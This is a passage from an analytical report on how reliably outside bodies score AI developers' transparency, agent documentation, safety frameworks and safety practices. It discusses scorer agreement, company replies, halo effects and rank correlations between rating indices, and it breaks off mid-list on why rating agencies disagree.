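Double scoring can't reveal an omission in a report that both scorers read. Wan and colleagues got a sense of how common such omissions might be by having an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search the same official sources for the six companies without reports of their own. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that they had found on eight.

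The agent did best on downstream indicators, where small pieces of information are scattered across many pages. It added almost nothing on upstream indicators, which usually require a close reading of a few technical documents. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings.

The researchers combined both sets of findings before scoring the companies. If they had relied only on their own search, both scorers could have agreed on undeserved zeros. The extra information on the 13 indicators may not have changed every score, though, because it could repeat a known fact or still fall short of what the indicator requires.

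Searching in English can cause similar omissions. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between American and other companies may arise because English searches find less about non-American companies.

### How far replies moved the scores

The 2023 replies are the clearest test of whether the scorers had made mistakes, because companies could cite only information that was public on 15 September 2023 and so could not raise a score with a new disclosure. All ten companies responded. Eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points.

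The companies contested 70 scores and gained ten points. The draft scores included roughly 640 zeros, so the companies overturned fewer than 2 percent of them. This suggests that the researchers seldom withheld a point that the public record clearly supported. But the companies had only two working weeks to respond, and two companies contested nothing.

Many of the failed challenges arose because companies had misread the definition of an indicator or the researchers' justification for a score. Bommasani and colleagues used these cases to improve the wording. If company staff can misread an indicator, outside scorers probably can too.

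In 2024, companies could disclose new information in their original reports and during several weeks of emails and video calls. On average, they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which gained them 14.2 points. Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. Some new statements earned no points, such as AI21 Labs' description of the typical internet user as wealthy, young and male, which wasn't enough for a point on who had created its training data.

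The 14.2 points include the original reports as well as the replies, so they aren't comparable with the 1.25 points from 2023. But they help explain why the average score rose by 21 points between the two editions. The points for new disclosures equal about two-thirds of that increase. The rest reflects a different set of companies and models, documents published in the meantime, and perhaps evidence that the 2023 search had missed.

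Three companies make a closer comparison possible, because the researchers assessed the same model in both years:

| Company and model | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |

In its only new disclosure, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough. On the other 99 indicators, the company's own report gave the same result as the outsiders' search.

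By contrast, new information accounted for roughly half of AI21 Labs' 75 points. The other 38 or so points came from information that was already public when the 2024 round began, but the company had scored 25 a few months earlier. It may have published the extra information in between, or the researchers may have missed it in 2023.

In 2025, all 13 companies received their draft scores. Wan and colleagues report that companies "clarified, corrected, or otherwise updated" their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, with a median of 21. Scores rose by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

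### Why 18.9 updates are not 18.9 errors

The 18.9 updates and the roughly 11 disagreements per 100 scores measure different things and probably cover different sets of companies, so they don't show that companies found more mistakes than the second scorer did.

The disagreement rate covers all 13 companies, but the averages for the reply stage most likely cover only the seven that submitted their own reports. Wan and colleagues don't specify which companies these averages cover, but scores are whole numbers, so the total gain must be one too. A total gain of 68 points across seven companies gives the reported average of 9.71. No whole number of points gives that average across all 13 companies, or across nine companies if Anthropic and DeepSeek, which replied without having written reports, are added to the seven. The average of 18.9 updates also fits seven companies, with a total of 132.

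If so, 132 updates produced a net gain of 68 points, so many updates evidently left the score unchanged. Even where a score changed, the draft may have been right given the evidence available at the time. For example, if Meta had replied to its draft by stating how many chips it used for Llama 4, the score would have risen from 0 to 1, although neither scorer had made a mistake.

Wan and colleagues don't separate corrections from new disclosures. The 2023 edition allowed only corrections, so its result gives a rough guide. If companies in 2025 had also gained 1.25 points each from corrections, these would make up about an eighth of the 9.71-point increase. The true share could be quite different, because the indicators had changed and the 2023 scores didn't start from companies' own reports. The researchers also made a small number of changes in 2025 to apply their standards more consistently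 across companies.

The number of errors could also be higher than 18.9. Companies have little reason to report points they didn't deserve, and neither figure includes mistakes that both the scorers and the company missed.

Settling the scorers' disagreements differently would typically change a company's total by a point or two, whereas the reply stage changed it by almost ten. A reader who looks only at the scorers' 89.4 percent agreement would underestimate how much a score depends on the company's cooperation.

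### Whether companies' replies can be trusted

Companies want high scores, so they will report when they were wrongly denied a point but not when they were wrongly given one. No one else takes part in the reply stage to argue for lower scores, so the stage is much better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

The researchers can also confirm that a company has made a statement more easily than that the statement is true. In 2024, the developers of three models stated that they hadn't used outside workers to create training data, which outsiders have little means of checking. The average score for data labour rose from 17 percent in 2023 to 50 percent, but without those three models it would have been 36 percent. Companies also chose which model the researchers would assess that year, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that a company could have picked the one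 it was most open about.

These concerns apply less to 2023, when a company had to point to an existing public document. The researchers could read the document and judge it whatever the company's motive, and they rejected most of the challenges. New disclosures deserve more caution, but they become public, so customers, journalists and former employees can compare them with what they know.

A higher score isn't always in a company's interest, because disclosure can expose it to lawsuits or help competitors. In 2025, Amazon stated that it doesn't publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Some companies told the 2024 researchers that they had the information but didn't want to release it. Others didn't have it, or would have needed approval from lawyers, engineers and executives. A zero can therefore mean that people at the company know the information but haven't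 published it, or that nobody there has worked it out.

Companies can also underrate themselves. In 2023, the researchers sometimes found evidence that satisfied an indicator in documents the company itself hadn't thought sufficient. In 2024, they dropped this check and took it at face value when a company reported nothing on an indicator.

The bigger problem for comparisons between companies is uneven participation. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in 2025, and only seven agreed to submit reports. One that declined said its team was too busy. Two companies with equally open public records could get different scores because only one had staff to prepare a report and respond to the draft.

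The raters also have ties to the industry. One of the lead researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say the centre's partnerships didn't affect the results. They also publish the companies' reports, so other researchers can rescore the same evidence.

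## Scoring what developers publish about agents, evaluations and safety plans

The Foundation Model Transparency Index had two people score every item separately and let companies reply to the drafts. Few projects that rate developers' documents do both. Four recent projects cover AI agents, tests of social impact, plans for severe risks, and the risks that developers name in model cards. Their agreement figures come from very different kinds of checking, so these figures need careful reading.

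### Two editions of the AI Agent Index

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human involvement, for example by opening web pages, filling in forms and running code. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 agents as they stood on 31 December 2024. Each agent has a card with 33 fields, including the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and any safety testing by outsiders. Several authors reviewed the cards' roughly 2,200 entries, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

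Casper and colleagues also sent each developer a draft card and asked for corrections, and 36 percent responded. They chose not to turn the cards into scorecards, partly because developers could game a score with token disclosures. Leaving out scores also avoids having to decide how many points a vague safety policy deserves. Readers can still count the blanks, as Casper and colleagues do themselves. They found that only 13 of the 67 agents had a public safety policy, and five had published internal safety evaluations.

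*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer agents in more depth, with 45 fields for each of 30 widely used products such as ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Seven authors divided the work by subject, so the same expert handled a given field for all 30 agents. This helps keep each field consistent across agents but is less suitable for comparing fields. If the person who covered safety searched less thoroughly than the person who covered pricing, safety would have more blanks for that reason alone.

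At least one other annotator reviewed each entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7 percent, and settled them by discussion. Scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index disagreed on 11 to 15 percent of items, but they worked separately, whereas the agent reviewers checked existing entries. A reviewer who sees a plausible entry with a link beside it may well accept it, even if they would have written something different. If the first annotator found nothing, the reviewer has to repeat the search to discover an omission.

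Companies had four weeks, from 12 December 2025 to 11 January 2026, to correct the draft entries about them. Only 23 percent responded in any form, and four of 30 sent substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues attribute the lower response rate than in the earlier edition to the mix of developers, since that edition included academic groups, which replied more often. As a result, no insider checked most entries in detail. A company that didn't reply may not have read its entry, so its silence doesn't show that the entry is correct.

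### "None found" is not "none"

When Casper and colleagues had no information for a field, they wrote "None" or "Unknown". A reader who sees "None" under outside testing could easily conclude that no outsider had tested the agent.

The 2026 edition separates these cases. "None found" means the annotators found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the absence of something, and "Not applicable" means the field doesn't fit the agent. The instructions to annotators are less clear. Their list of standard markers omits plain "None". Annotators were to write "None found" only if they were confident that the information didn't exist, and "UNSURE" if they suspected that it might exist somewhere. The choice of marker therefore depended partly on how much annotators trusted their own searches.

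Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17 percent). Among the 240 safety fields, they found none for 135 (56 percent). For example, they found no documented way to stop four agents that run autonomously, including HubSpot Breeze and IBM watsonx. The software may well have a stop button that the documentation doesn't mention. The annotators explored some products' interfaces but ran no experiments.

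Likewise, developers have published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, though they may have tested them privately. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have internal safety documents that outsiders could not find.

Raters can reach different answers even on whether a document exists. In their main findings, Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system card, a long report on a system's tests and risks: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One reason may be that the entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, the underlying model. Their rules exclude tests of the underlying model alone unless the developer puts them in context, so careful readers could disagree about whether that section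 counts.

### Two separate raters for social-impact evaluations

Reuel and colleagues provide the best reliability data of the four projects. They scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The scores measure how much detail each source gives about evaluations in seven areas, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of content moderators.

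Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Usually one person scored each item, with spot checks, but two people separately scored a random sample of 390 items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the 140 items from release reports and 0.83 for the 250 from later sources. Only the second figure passes 0.80, the level for firm conclusions. The gaps between the two raters' scores were mostly small:

| Gap between the two scores, on a scale from 0 to 3 | Items | Share |
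|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 85.4% |
| One level | 42 | 10.8% |
| Two levels | 13 | 3.3% |
| Three levels | 2 | 0.5% |

A gap of three levels means that one rater found no evaluation and the other found a fully described one, so one of them probably overlooked a passage. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because the published figures don't show which levels the raters confused.

Some of the agreement was easy to reach because about two-thirds of all scores for release reports were 0, rising to 92 percent for the labour of data workers and content moderators. Alpha is still fairly high.

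Reuel and colleagues also examined whether some volunteers were stricter than others. In five of the seven areas, differences between items explained more of the variation than differences between raters. For sensitive content, such as hate speech, the spread between items was almost five times the spread between raters. Clearer rules for items that are hard to score would therefore probably help more than asking strict raters to be more lenient.

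The study doesn't mention giving developers a chance to point out any reports it had missed before publication. Some of its many co-authors disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations it covers.

### What a zero leaves out

To learn why so much goes unreported, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in autumn 2025. Seven worked at companies or non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

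Some of the missing work was never done. One interviewee at a non-profit blamed a lack of research staff, and one at a company said that most of the areas have no meaningful tests. Another company employee said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption", affect business metrics or are legally required.

Companies also do some work that they don't publicize. The same employee said that the field considers bias "to a reasonable extent" but that "we downplay" it in the current political climate. A low score for bias could therefore reflect the company's report accurately but understate its work. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the sample was small and came through the researchers' own contacts.

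OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report and published its own fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental information about Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared roughly six to 18 months after release. In each case, a rater who entered 0 on release day would have been right about the public record, but we can't tell from the dates whether the developers already had the results by then.

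### Plans for severe risks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for managing severe risks from its most advanced models, such as help with building biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' plans on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scoring was done for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

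Only one researcher initially scored the plans on risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and only one other scored them on governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores and the reasoning, and the team revised them to resolve disagreements. Stelling and colleagues report that "minimal substantial disagreement" remained but give no statistic, so readers can't tell how closely two people scoring independently would have agreed.

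This division of labour also makes one of their findings harder to interpret. By their calculation, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. That may be right, but a more generous governance scorer would produce the same pattern. The reviewers may have corrected for this, though they checked mainly for consistency across companies.

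Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company or another researcher can challenge any score. The scoring process as described does not include a step for companies to respond.

They list three limits on what the scores mean. A company's practice may differ from its documents, the scores reflect the presence of commitments and not their quality, and evaluators could reasonably differ. The second limit is hard to reconcile with their scale, because choosing between its levels requires judging quality, at least of the plan as written. A criterion earns 50 percent if the plan addresses it moderately, 75 percent if the treatment is thorough with minor gaps, and 90 percent if it seems robust and mature.

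Cohere's plan excludes nuclear and radiological risks on the grounds that research on the likelihood of such harm isn't mature enough. Despite giving an explicit reason, Cohere scored no more than 10 percent on the criterion for justifying exclusions, where only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored higher than that. The scorer evidently found Cohere's reason weak, and another evaluator might have given it 25 or 50 percent.

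If all criteria counted equally, a scorer who gave 25 extra points on one criterion in ten would raise a company's total by 2.5 points. That could reorder companies near the median but would not bring Cohere close to Anthropic.

A company may also fail to do what its plan promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Other companies may do more than they write down. Stelling and colleagues doubt that this is common, since a company with strong practices has little reason to hide the non-sensitive parts. They also note that some companies with small safety teams outscored companies with larger ones, and suggest that the larger teams may lack influence. But the scores would look the same if the larger teams did good work that their companies' plans described badly.

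### Risks that developers name and harms that reporters find

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers warn about with what later goes wrong. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of July 2024. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections still contained the unfilled template. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,863 risks.

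They used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories. For comparison, they took 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from 43 research and industry frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table shows five of the categories as a share of each source:

| Category | Model cards | Research repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
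| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the risks in model cards concern discrimination and toxic content (44 percent) or technical failures and limitations (37 percent). These categories account for 27 and 24 percent of incidents.

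Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The large gap for malicious use is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. The shares in each column must add up to 100 percent, so a card that lists many technical limits lowers the share of malicious use even if it also warns clearly about fraud. Rao and colleagues also counted duplicates in this comparison, so a paragraph that developers copied into a thousand cards counts a thousand times.

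The sources also cover different systems. One of the incidents involved a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. The developer of a small language model on Hugging Face had no reason to warn about that.

Each source has its own gaps:

- Model cards miss the risks of every model whose developer left the section empty, and anything recorded only on other platforms or in internal company files.
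- The research repository covers only part of the academic literature, and a risk's share of the list doesn't indicate how often the harm occurs.
- The incident database misses what the press doesn't report, such as a slow decline in the quality of jobs.

None of the three sources includes views collected directly from users and affected communities. When two sources differ, the difference alone can't show which is closer to the truth. The comparison also doesn't test whether a particular developer's warnings were right, because it doesn't match model cards to incidents involving the same models.

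Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's output with human annotations but do not report how often two people agreed with each other. The model matched human annotations for 90 percent of a sample of 50 cards when it extracted risks, and for 84 percent of 50 risks when it assigned categories. They had adjusted the prompts until the output matched human labels, so these figures may overstate how well the model agrees with people.

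When the researchers instead reviewed the labels in the finished catalogue, they judged fewer than 1 percent to be wrong. The difference is partly because the categories overlap. One entry in the research repository describes an ideal system used for a purpose its creators didn't intend. GPT-4o called this malicious use, whereas the repository lists it under system failures. A reviewer could accept either label, but two people labelling it separately might well choose different ones. The AI Agent Index's 2.7 percent discrepancy rate could be low for the same reason.

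### Whether a document says something and whether a practice is adequate

Raters should agree more on what a document says than on whether a practice is good enough. If two raters disagree about whether a safety framework names an executive responsible for risk, one of them can usually settle it by pointing to the sentence. To judge whether the arrangement is adequate, they need to know whether that executive can stop a release and has ever done so. The framework may not contain those facts, so each rater has to guess. They also need a standard for how much power is enough, and they can set it differently even when they have the same facts.

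The four projects test this claim only in part:

| Project | What raters decided | Published result | Did the second rater start from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | What public sources state about an agent | Discrepancies in 2.7% of fields | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | How much detail a report gives, from 0 to 3 | 85.4% exact agreement; alpha 0.75 and 0.83 | Yes |
| Stelling and colleagues | How fully a plan addresses a criterion | None | No |
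| Rao and colleagues | Which risks a card names, and in which category | 90% and 84% agreement between model and people | Yes |

Reuel and colleagues' results support half of the claim, showing that separate raters can agree well on what documents report. The other half needs outside evidence, because none of the projects had two people separately judge whether a practice was adequate. The closest comparison is the small security exercise described earlier, in which two assessors rated the strength of controls, also from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 percent of 30 cases, compared with 85.4 percent for Reuel and colleagues' raters. In both studies, about 96 percent of scores were within one level of each other. Exact agreement was lower for the strength of controls, as expected, but 30 cases are few, and the many zeros in Reuel and colleagues' data made exact matches easier.

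The Claude Code and Cohere examples also suggest that the claim's distinction is slightly off, because reasonable raters could disagree about both even though both disputes concern what a document contains. Agreement is probably easiest when a document omits the topic or gives a specific fact, and harder when the information is partial or vague. It depends on how much raters have to add to the text, and judging adequacy usually requires them to add the most.

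A direct test would take little work. Two people could read the same 12 frameworks and separately record whether each one names an executive responsible for risk, then judge whether that executive has enough power to stop a release.

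## Expert panel grades and agreement between rating bodies

Some raters go beyond a document's contents and judge whether a company's safety practices are good enough. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index's Summer 2026 edition in July.

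### How the AI Safety Index makes a grade

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The Institute's staff collected mostly public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it in grading sheets. They also sent each company 35 questions on matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing rules, and five companies answered.

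Seven experts volunteered, and each graded every company with one letter per domain, only in the domains that matched their expertise. The grading sheets described what each letter should mean but set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. In the current harms domain, for example, one reviewer could therefore rely mainly on safety benchmarks and another on lawsuits over users' suicides.

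The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains. The four indicators of existential safety therefore have the same total weight as the ten indicators of information sharing. Each reviewer's grade in a domain determines a twelfth of a company's final score if two people grade that domain, and a thirty-sixth if six do.

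The table also includes the scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | Yes |
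| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | No |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | No |

The letter grades depend heavily on rounding. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+. The published grades are consistent with always rounding down. OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03, though the report's text still lists the 2.28 as a C+. The trade publication eWeek ran the headline *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). If scores had been rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have had a B- and only Mistral would have failed.

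### Missing information and low grades

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators, and it also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but the reviewers could also consider details that other companies supplied in the survey. As with the transparency index, however, companies with more to report may be more willing to answer. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, yet their scores differ by only 0.01.

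The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It left out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because companies rarely publish anything about them.

When grading governance at the lower-ranked companies, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Both comments would fit a company with excellent internal protections as well as one where employees are afraid to speak.

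### Confidential grades

The Institute publishes averages and selected comments but keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, alpha or even the range of grades. A domain grade of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F.

Because reviewers choose their own weights, they are likely to disagree somewhat even when they accept the same facts, and they can treat companies unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use, but according to the Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They did so because of a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school. The published grades don't show how much this lowered Anthropic's grade, or whether similar work by the others would have lowered theirs.

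Reviewers may want anonymity so that they can grade powerful companies frankly. The Institute could keep them anonymous and still publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain, or a single alpha for the whole panel.

### What averaging seven opinions can do

An average of several reviewers is more reliable than a single reviewer. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, shows by how much:

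R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer, k is the number of reviewers and R is the reliability of their average grade. We can think of r as the share of the variance in one reviewer's grades that reflects differences between companies that reviewers agree on. The remaining share, 1 − r, is specific to that reviewer. Averaging the grades of k reviewers leaves the shared variance unchanged and divides the rest by k, so R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

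If one reviewer's reliability is 0.3, seven reviewers together reach (7 × 0.3) / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75. That is a large gain, but not all seven graded every domain:

| Reliability of one reviewer | Average of three | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The panel's true r is unknown. A value of 0.3 isn't too pessimistic for expert judgement, since agreement among three psychiatrists who rated AI responses to mental health messages ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Companies may be easier to tell apart than those responses, because some publish long safety frameworks and others have none.

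The formula assumes that reviewers err independently. If all seven share a bias, the formula treats that bias as part of their common view, which raises R. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), points out that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. These members know the field and may well be right, but a panel of experts who thought the risks were small could be equally reliable and give quite different grades for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+.

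Mistral raised a related objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, because the businesses that use Mistral's models add their own safety controls. Better agreement between reviewers wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about what a developer should be responsible for.

### Which gaps could be noise

We don't have the individual grades, so we have to assume how far the reviewers differed. Suppose all seven gave each company an overall score, and their scores for any one company had a standard deviation of 0.5 grade points. For a company with an average of 2.2, about two-thirds of the reviewers would fall between a C- and a B-. This standard deviation leaves out differences in general strictness, which raise or lower every company's score and so cancel out when companies are compared.

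With an assumed spread of 0.5, the standard error of one company's average is 0.5 / √7, or 0.19. The standard error of the difference between two companies is √2 times larger, or 0.27, so a gap must exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. If the assumed spread is 0.3, that threshold falls to about 0.31.

| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | Assumed spread of 0.3 | Assumed spread of 0.5 |
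|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | Clear | Could be noise |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | Could be noise | Could be noise |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | Clear | Clear |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | Clear | Could be noise |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | Could be noise | Could be noise |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | Could be noise | Could be noise |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | Could be noise | Could be noise |
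| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | Could be noise | Could be noise |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (2.66 against 2.28) is clear only if the spread is below about 0.36, or roughly one step on the grading scale. The ranking of Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud (0.88 against 0.87) is not meaningful under any realistic assumption. The division between the top three companies and the rest is much more reliable.

These margins are rough. At least some domains had fewer than seven graders, which tends to widen the margins. A reviewer may also be too harsh on a company in one domain and too kind in another, which would narrow them.

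Changes between editions need the same caution. The Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and that xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in the winter edition, so Meta's rise could be noise. xAI's drop of 0.52 points is less likely to be noise, but it has several possible causes. Reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. In the same edition, the Institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and xAI stopped answering the survey. The top three companies kept their order, but the order of the next five changed almost completely.

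### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a company influences every score they give it. For example, a reviewer who trusts a company may read its vague whistleblowing policy more generously than the same policy from a company they distrust. The domain scores then look like separate evidence but partly reflect the same opinion.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, found signs of this at a global bank. Panels of bank staff watched vendors demonstrate ten platforms for building AI agents, then scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including memory, planning and ease of use. The nine scores rose and fell together almost perfectly. Cronbach's alpha measures this tendency. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it compares the dimensions with each other, not the raters.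 For n dimensions, it is:

α = n / (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the dimensions' variances / variance of the total scores)

If the dimensions are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. In the bank's scores, the separate variances add up to about 26 and the variance of the totals is about 198, so alpha is 9/8 × (1 − 26/198), or 0.98.

Ali and colleagues conclude that the panels measured presentation as much as capability. In their view, scores for memory and for support of technical standards should not be so closely correlated across products with such different histories. That is plausible, but a good vendor may be good at many things. The panels also ranged from about three to ten raters per platform, and an unusually generous panel would raise all nine of its platform's scores. The bank didn't keep each rater's scores, so nobody can tell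 these explanations apart or calculate how closely the raters agreed.

The rank correlation with the total score was only 0.66 for ease of use, compared with at least 0.93 for every other dimension. Microsoft's and Glean's platforms both scored 5.00 for ease of use, although Microsoft's total was 20 points higher. Raters may find it easier to set aside their general impression of a platform when they can judge a feature directly.

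Halo effects also occur in ratings of companies. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019) studied agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance conduct for investors. They found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in specific categories.

The AI Safety Index's grades are also highly consistent across domains. If we convert the published grades to numbers, Cronbach's alpha across the six domains is about 0.97. This doesn't prove a halo effect, since a company with a large safety team may really do better in every domain. One gap can also lower several grades, as when a company without a safety framework has no risk thresholds to test its models against. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are exceptions. Both received an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, the domain with the most outside benchmark results.

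Ali and colleagues recommend reducing halo effects by using separate evidence for each dimension, separate scoring sessions or specialist panels, and a random order. The index already assigns reviewers to domains by expertise, which should help. Ali and colleagues also recommend keeping every rater's scores so that others can check agreement.

### Whether rating bodies rank companies alike

Another way to test the grades is to compare them with those of other bodies. SaferAI's ratings, which Stelling and colleagues published, cover companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, uses seven weighted categories to score efforts to prevent catastrophe. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure.

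| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 (place among these eight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | – | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 1% | 4 |
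| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely two rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies in both rankings, and d is the difference between a company's two places. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI have five companies in common and differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Each of these two companies differs by one place between the rankings, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90.

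| Rankings compared | Shared companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.94 |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 |
| AI Lab Watch and transparency index | 6 | 0.83 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.81 |
| AI Safety Index and transparency index | 8 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 0.54 |

All four rankings place Anthropic first among the companies they share, and xAI at or near the bottom. The bodies agree fairly well on broad order, despite their different methods. But the correlations are based on very few companies. Two random rankings of five companies would match as closely as the AI Safety Index and SaferAI about one time in 24.

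A small change in the rankings can also change the correlation a lot. The winter edition of the AI Safety Index is closer in time to SaferAI's ratings than the other edition, but its correlation with them is only 0.70. The whole difference between the two editions' correlations comes from xAI and Meta, which were 0.07 points apart in the winter edition and in the opposite order.

Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. In its safety frameworks domain, the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a B-, which most readers would take as fairly good. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34 percent, which sounds like a clear failure. The two scales have different standards, since SaferAI's top marks require practices modelled on industries such as aviation. Readers who want to know whether a framework is adequate, and not just better than a competitor's, get very different answers from the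 two ratings.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues worked out why rating agencies disagree by sorting all their indicators into one common set of categories. Their comparison covered six agencies and separated three sources of disagreement:

- Scope: the agencies cover different categories.
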